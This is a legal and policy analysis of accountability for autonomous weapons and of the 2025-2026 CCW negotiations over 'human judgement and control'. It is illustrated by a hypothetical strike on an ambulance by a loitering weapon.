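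Armies can discipline people without a criminal trial. An army can remove a colonel from command for poor judgement, for example, even if no court would convict her. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) describes the legal scholar J. Kraska's notion of command accountability, which includes administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility and is meant to fit the way armed forces work. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dickinson, 2018) calls the importance of administrative accountability "overlooked". Bo and colleagues also favour administrative investigations, because they expect breaches with autonomous weapons to come more often from collective failures than from one person's intent. The weakness of administrative measures is that the army investigates and judges its own conduct, often in private.

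### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Command responsibility punishes commanders for what they failed to prevent, so it seems to avoid the problem of intent. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the doctrine will need to change to deal with autonomous systems, and Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting both the doctrine and the rules on accomplices. Adapting the doctrine is difficult because it presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and Spadaro finds that a weapon does not fit the doctrine at any step.

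- The commander needs a subordinate. Courts look for signs of effective control such as the power to promote and discipline people, which make sense only between human beings. Commanders can withdraw or redirect a weapon, but they can do that with any weapon.
- The subordinate needs to have committed a crime. Most crimes require a guilty mind, which a machine cannot have.
- The commander needs to be able to punish the crime or refer it for prosecution. Nobody can prosecute a weapon, so the commander could never perform this part of the duty.

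The doctrine of command responsibility still applies when a person commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon and a superior fails to act. But if the person who launched the weapon had no criminal intent, there is no crime for which the superior could be held responsible.

Buchan and Tsagourias, who write about cyber weapons, argue the opposite. A soldier is a subordinate because he works within a system of orders, supervision and correction, and an autonomous weapon can be part of such a system too. Commanders can give it tasks, monitor it and shut it down. Whether this amounts to effective control depends on the weapon's design, and Buchan and Tsagourias would exclude any weapon that pursued a goal outside its orders. Commanders also have a duty to "repress" crimes, a word that the judges in the Bemba case defined to include restraining and holding back. A commander could therefore repress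 a weapon's wrongful attacks by having engineers correct the fault, or by withdrawing the weapon until they have.

To address intent, Buchan and Tsagourias rely on cases in which a soldier has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Some lawyers think a commander can still be liable for failing to prevent what such a soldier did. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that the wrongful act is enough to make a commander liable, so the commander of a weapon that attacks civilians can be liable even though the weapon has no mind. Spadaro replies that an excuse is a rare exception for someone who could normally commit a crime, whereas a machine never could.

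Spadaro has the better reading of the current law. Article 86 refers to a breach by "a subordinate", and courts should not stretch criminal law to convict people it did not clearly cover. Buchan and Tsagourias are more persuasive about what a responsible commander should do, and Spadaro agrees that the doctrine helps to define those duties. Buchan and Tsagourias would also extend the duties to an officer who takes over a unit later. Courts have not held new commanders liable for crimes committed before they arrived, but a new commander who learns that the weapon has hit an ambulance should have it reassessed before using it again.

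Miller uses the doctrine to define meaningful human control. A weapon meets the definition if its design lets commanders understand it, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. Miller argues that an attack can be unforeseeable only the first time. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unknown fault, the commander has probably broken no law, but a commander who keeps using such bombs without an inquiry may be criminally liable. If investigators cannot explain what a weapon did, commanders may have to severely restrict its use or stop using it.

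This gives reporting a direct effect on liability, but it also creates a loophole. If headquarters records the ambulance as an army truck, nobody there will know about the first accident, and the next one will also count as the first. Miller's rule works only if somebody checks the weapon's reports against another source. The rule also doesn't answer Spadaro's objection when Miller applies command responsibility to a case in which no person has committed a crime.

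### Who answers for the ambulance

The answer depends largely on the clinic's telephone call. In the case described, the sergeant recorded the warning, but the colonel never saw it.

| Theory | Who answers | What investigators must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional war crime | Probably nobody | Someone meant to hit the ambulance or knew that the weapon would | Messages and who opened them |
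| Reckless war crime, where a court accepts it | The colonel, if she knew the road might fill up and ignored the risk | Awareness of the risk when she chose six hours | Her written assessment, traffic forecasts, analysts' warnings |
| Command responsibility, as Spadaro reads it | Nobody, unless a subordinate committed a crime | A human crime, and a superior who failed to act | Orders and testimony |
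| Command responsibility, as Buchan and Tsagourias would adapt it | Perhaps the colonel | She should have known and could have recalled the weapon | Test results, earlier incidents, the radio log |
| Sparrow's account | The colonel, as with artillery | The weapon only carried out her instructions | The target profile and software |
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces breached IHL, for instance by neglecting a feasible precaution | The liaison log and the time needed for a recall |
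| Military discipline | The colonel, the sergeant or whoever organised the liaison office | Someone neglected a duty | Standing orders, training records, interviews |

Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise here, because the weapon matched a target to a profile and made no choice of the kind he had in mind. The difficulty with a weapon this simple is legal, because several people were careless but possibly none of them committed a war crime. The case against the state is stronger, because the warning reached headquarters 55 minutes before the attack, the radio link was available, and a recall would have taken perhaps a minute.

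If the colonel had read the message at 09:15 and left the weapon flying, a prosecutor could argue that she knew what would happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence might reply that she only failed to stop an attack. Bo and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about whether such an omission can be a war crime. If the clinic had never called, investigators would examine her decision to rely for six hours on one look at the road. If she had good reason to expect no traffic, she might not be at fault.

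The engineers who wrote the target profile are harder to prosecute. They may have finished before the war began, when the law on war crimes did not yet apply to their work. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice to have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. The engineers' test reports would still be important evidence. If they warned in these reports that the software could not detect a red cross from above, and the colonel received the warning, she should have expected the weapon to attack an ambulance of this kind.

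The weapon's log contains very little of the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. Investigators would need the liaison office's log, a record of who opened each message, the colonel's reasons for choosing six hours, and the sergeant's account of why the warning went no further. If an army preserves only the weapon's data, it could reconstruct the attack to the second and still not know who should answer for it.

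## Writing the requirement into law and policy

The colonel whose weapon destroyed the ambulance had assessed the valley road before launch, so a rule requiring only that assessment would not have prevented the strike. She could still have recalled the weapon at any time before it struck. If the rule had also required people to keep judging the attack while the weapon searched, her headquarters would have needed a way to get the clinic's warning to her, and the ambulance might have been saved. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than ten years about which of these duties a commander should have and how to word it.

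### Five questions to ask about a rule

Most governments now agree that people must stay in charge of autonomous weapons, so a mention of "human control" in a text means little. Five questions help show how much a text requires.

1. Who must judge? "A human" could be almost anyone. At the GGE's final session, states discussed a clause that would let a weapon's mission change substantially if a human authorised the change. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records Belgium's worry that this human might work for the manufacturer. Belgium wanted the clause to specify a human operating the system.
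2. What must they judge? It could be the weapon in general, a type of mission, or this attack on this road.
3. When must they judge it? They might have to do so once before launch, or again whenever the situation changes.
4. What power do they have to act on their judgement? A colonel who learns about the ambulance but cannot recall the weapon has judgement without control.
5. Is the rule binding? A treaty binds the states that join it, while a government can rewrite its own policy. Within any text, "must" is stronger than "should", and "can include" is weaker than either.

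In September 2025, Pakistan drew the distinction behind the fourth question, between human judgement and human control. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, explains it. Human judgement covers decisions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Human control is the ability to carry out those decisions, for example by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack.

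### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and many campaigners and the ICRC still use it. Midway through the November 2026 Review Conference, the ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve such control over the use of force.

The phrase requires that a person have power over the use of force, but it doesn't specify what that person must judge or when. Whether a case meets the requirement depends on how one interprets "meaningful". The colonel chose the type of target, the road and the six hours, and she had a working radio link. One supporter of the phrase might conclude that she had meaningful control and used it carelessly, while another might reply that her control meant little if warnings could not reach her.

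No treaty contains the phrase, and the NGO Article 36 accepts that the phrase is not enough. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group called such terms an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific obligations to give it substance, covering the context of use and how well people understand the weapon.

### The American formulas

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The January 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". This makes clear who must judge, but "appropriate" leaves open when they must judge and what they must assess. American diplomats explained in a 2018 working paper that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgement does not require manual control of the weapon, only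 human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A decision to launch could therefore satisfy the requirement.

The duty also concerns the weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it by allowing judgement, even if a particular commander never exercises any. A separate clause requires users to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The directive also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive exempts from this review some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against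 sudden attack, which is the usual role of a gun like Phalanx.

The directive binds the department's own personnel. The department can rewrite it without asking Congress or any ally, and no other country has the right to enforce it.

Varella reports that the United States suggested replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care" in March 2026, and that many delegations objected. The American wording has some basis in existing law, which judges commanders on the information they had at the time, not what they learned later. But it is weaker than Directive 3000.09 on almost every question. It requires a human without specifying a commander or an operator, and it includes no power to act.

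Pakistan explained in September that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. A commander who took great care before launching a weapon that nobody could stop would meet the standard but lack the ability. By then the United States had moved some way towards its critics, proposing that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon.

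### China and Russia on human control

China told the Group that human control should be the core of the text and that judgement is part of control. China was therefore closer to the campaigners than to the United States on the general principle.

It wanted much less in the detailed provisions. It asked the Group to keep types of target as a way of limiting a weapon's effects but to remove duration, geographical area and scale. It had long resisted the word "responsible" in "responsible chain of command", which it considered subjective, and it argued that legal obligations are a state's internal affair. It also wanted designers to include a means of deactivation only "as needed". A Chinese working paper of 2022 had listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they would be lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond human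 expectations. A weapon that someone can switch off lacks the third feature, so it would fall outside that description.

Russia also endorses human control. At the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, it called such control important for compliance with IHL but said each state should choose the form and methods of that control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. A rule on those terms would let each state answer four of the five questions for itself.

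### How the words changed places

In March 2026 the GGE was working on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which a Reuters report in ThePrint described as a proposed way to keep these weapons within the law. Acheson reports that in January the Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restated existing IHL to the rules specific to autonomous weapons. This made it easier for a state to accept the phrase without agreeing that the law already required it.

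The draft final report that the Chair prepared for the last session still referred to "human judgement and control". During that session, from 31 August to 4 September, he showed a revised version on screen that changed the phrase to "control and human judgement".

Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

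The United Kingdom had a different reason. It argued that human mechanisms are only one of the many kinds of control armed forces use, and that the law requires a human being to make the legal judgements, such as the judgement of proportionality in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Measures of control then put those judgements into effect.

Opponents of the change pointed out that "human" now described only the judgement. Pakistan warned that readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. It argued that control is as human as judgement because people choose the area, duration and target profile. It also wanted judgement to come first because people have to decide what the law requires before they can apply it. Sri Lanka feared that responsibility would be harder to assign if control became a purely technical matter. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended linking "human" to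 both terms. Belgium saw "human judgement and control" as already a concession, since it and many other states had started from "meaningful human control".

The British point is correct but limited. The timer that would have ended the colonel's mission at 12:30 was a form of control that worked without anyone touching it. But the colonel had set the timer, so the older phrase would have covered it too. Greece accepted the new word order because the next sentence of the draft made clear that human beings exercise the control. The argument over that sentence mattered more than the one over word order.

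### Ireland's proposal and the objections to it

The second sentence of paragraph 36 in the Chair's revised draft stated that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will comply with IHL. They were to base this judgement on the anticipated effects of the attack.

Norway and Pakistan thought this sentence required too little, while Israel thought it required too much. Norway thought it implied that a decision before activation was always enough, which would conflict with the duty of constant care for civilians when circumstances change. Pakistan worried that a state could meet the requirement by making the determination in good faith, however little power it had to restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel argued that IHL does not require a human determination for each use, and proposed replacing that part with a condition that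 the use "will comply with applicable IHL", which concerns the outcome rather than the process.

Ireland proposed a different sentence, which would have said that people do not need constant direct control, but must make the judgements the law requires and must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation.

Singapore objected that constant human control would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. It also thought that such control contradicted the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which no person can call off the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to abort it. Finland suggested keeping the proposal without the words "throughout the operation of the system".

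Norway answered that Ireland's text did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires that judgement. This reading deals with most of Singapore's objection, because the officers in charge of an air-defence gun make their main judgement when they choose its mode, and they can act on it then. Norway proposed making its reading explicit with an addition covering cases "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

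The United States offered a weaker alternative, a list of measures for people to take "to the extent feasible": redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement, or otherwise monitoring the weapon and intervening. It pointed out that feasibility is already a test in the law on precautions and in earlier CCW protocols.

The ambulance case shows how these texts differ. In one version, the colonel's radio link works. In the other, she knows before launch that the enemy will jam it. Existing IHL applies in both, so the table lists only what each text would add to it.

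| Text | Link works: what follows from the clinic's call? | Link jammed: may she launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's revised draft | Perhaps nothing, since she judged the attack lawful before launch | Yes, if she judges that the attack will be lawful |
| Israel's version | Nothing beyond what IHL already requires | Yes, if the attack will comply with IHL |
| American measures | Someone should intervene if feasible, and here it was | Yes, because a recall would not be feasible |
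| Ireland's proposal | She must be able to act on a new judgement, and she is | No, as Singapore and Finland read it |
| Norway's version | Someone must reassess the attack and be able to stop it | Only if nothing is likely to happen that calls for a new judgement |

Norway's version fits the duties of command best. It allows fast defensive weapons and would have required the colonel's headquarters to act on the call. It would also limit armies considerably by ruling out long missions behind enemy jamming wherever civilians might arrive.

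### Control over effects

The ICRC agreed with Ireland, France, Switzerland and others that IHL does not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon. It requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, meaning they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. For example, a gun crew cannot steer a shell in flight, but controls its effects by choosing the shell, the target and the moment to fire. With an autonomous weapon, people would exercise more of this control by setting limits on area, time and type of target.

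On this view, people need not supervise a weapon constantly, but a decision to launch it is not always sufficient. The ICRC therefore insisted that every measure in paragraph 38 of the draft should apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. The list of measures was close to the one in the December 2025 draft, and the ICRC regarded it as a minimum. The list set no maximum area or duration, and several measures required only that people "can" do something.

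Israel, Australia and Canada read the same list as examples from which a state chooses what it needs. Bangladesh objected that wording such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" would turn safeguards into options. Sri Lanka thought that armies could invoke the operational context to lower the standard whenever a fight became difficult. Norway praised the Chair's opening words for the list as "quite clever" because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording helped the Group reach consensus, but a commander could not learn from such a list whether a weapon needs a stop command.

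The United States accepted that three measures are always necessary: use within a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians. This is more than its March wording required. A commander would always have to assess the effects beforehand, but the power to stop the weapon later would still depend on feasibility.

### What the final report kept and lost

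AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries joined the September consensus on the Group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari calls the agreement on a set of elements a significant diplomatic breakthrough.

The phrase "control and human judgement" remained in the report. Presenting the report to the preparatory meeting a week later, the Chair said it required both to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and specified how people exercise them and related measures. The legal phrase resembles one that the United States had suggested in place of the broader "international law, in particular IHL". The paragraph numbers had changed since the debate. In Türkiye's statement shortly before adoption, paragraph 36(d) covered mission parameters and paragraph 37 covered legal reviews.

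Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the Chair's draft of June and found that the Group had dropped several safeguards.

- A ban on using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires.
- A requirement that people be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the weapon's behaviour.
- A bar on making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully.
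- A new legal review after changes that affect how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.
- A limit on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself.
- A ban on substantial changes to targets or mission parameters without human approval.

Some weaker provision on mission parameters may have remained. A few hours before adoption, Türkiye recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions, including those for navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person had already authorised.

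The ban on unpredictable effects caused one of the sharpest arguments. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limit". It said that IHL requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. The United States thought the clause repeated another one. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law. On this point Austria had the better argument, because nobody can assess whether civilian harm will be excessive without some idea of what the weapon will do.

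Russia, India and Israel complained that words like "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham supplied definitions the next day, describing traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. The loss of traceability matters most for investigations that depend on such records, like the one into the ambulance. The Chair told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, a looser version of the same idea.

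Denmark welcomed the removal of the limit on the number of engagements, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored. Norway argued that requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks was a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent.

Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that the result was well below its expectations. It said that important paragraphs were gone and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes "at last minute" to a text that had taken three years to write. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also expressed disappointment, but both it and Austria considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

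Türkiye joined the consensus with several reservations, recorded in the United Nations transcript. In its view, every "must" in the text reflects an existing obligation and applies to each state only so far as that state has accepted it. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept the protocol's duty of legal review merely because the report refers to such reviews. It rejected any reading that would require constant direct control or the sharing of source code and training data. It also opposed treating the Group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

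### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW consider and endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals for a treaty that had been made by the end of October. Seven countries wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, proposed fifteen days in 2027 and another fifteen in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Løvold took this as evidence of broad political support for international controls.

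The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, Jurist reports. It gave the Group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. They accepted the two-year period Schialer had proposed without committing to his protocol.

| State or group | What it wanted or said |
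|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A legally binding protocol |
| United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Russia | No new restrictions, because IHL already applies; further discussion within the CCW |
| China | A mandate that all states could accept |
| United Kingdom | A mandate with broad support that builds on the September report |
| Switzerland, which presided | Defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" |

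Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. According to Jurist, the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument. The CCW works by consensus, so even 127 of its 128 parties could not have forced the decision. The campaign called the outcome a diluted mandate.

The same rule will apply when the Group finishes drafting. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not join. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

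### What binds states today

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and none expressly requires a person to approve each target or to be able to stop such a weapon. The September report and the November mandate do not bind states to any rule on human judgement. A government without its own policy has only the general law to apply.

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind all parties to armed conflicts, through treaties or custom. Additional Protocol I also requires its parties to review new weapons and sets detailed duties for their commanders, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to it. Treaties on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, bind the states that have joined them.

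States disagree about how much human judgement IHL already requires. Australia regards human control and judgement as a way to comply with IHL, not as a separate obligation. Denmark accepts that no explicit rule demands them, but holds that using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement to comply. A careful commander may act the same way under either view. The views differ when an attack turns out to be lawful although nobody exercised judgement about it, a result that would satisfy someone who looks only at the outcome.

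Existing law also applies to the ambulance. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection, as medical vehicles do. But the article does not specify whose knowledge counts, and at headquarters only the sergeant knew about the clinic's call. It also does not specify how quickly a warning must reach the commander, or whether a weapon must have a radio link so that she can act on the warning.
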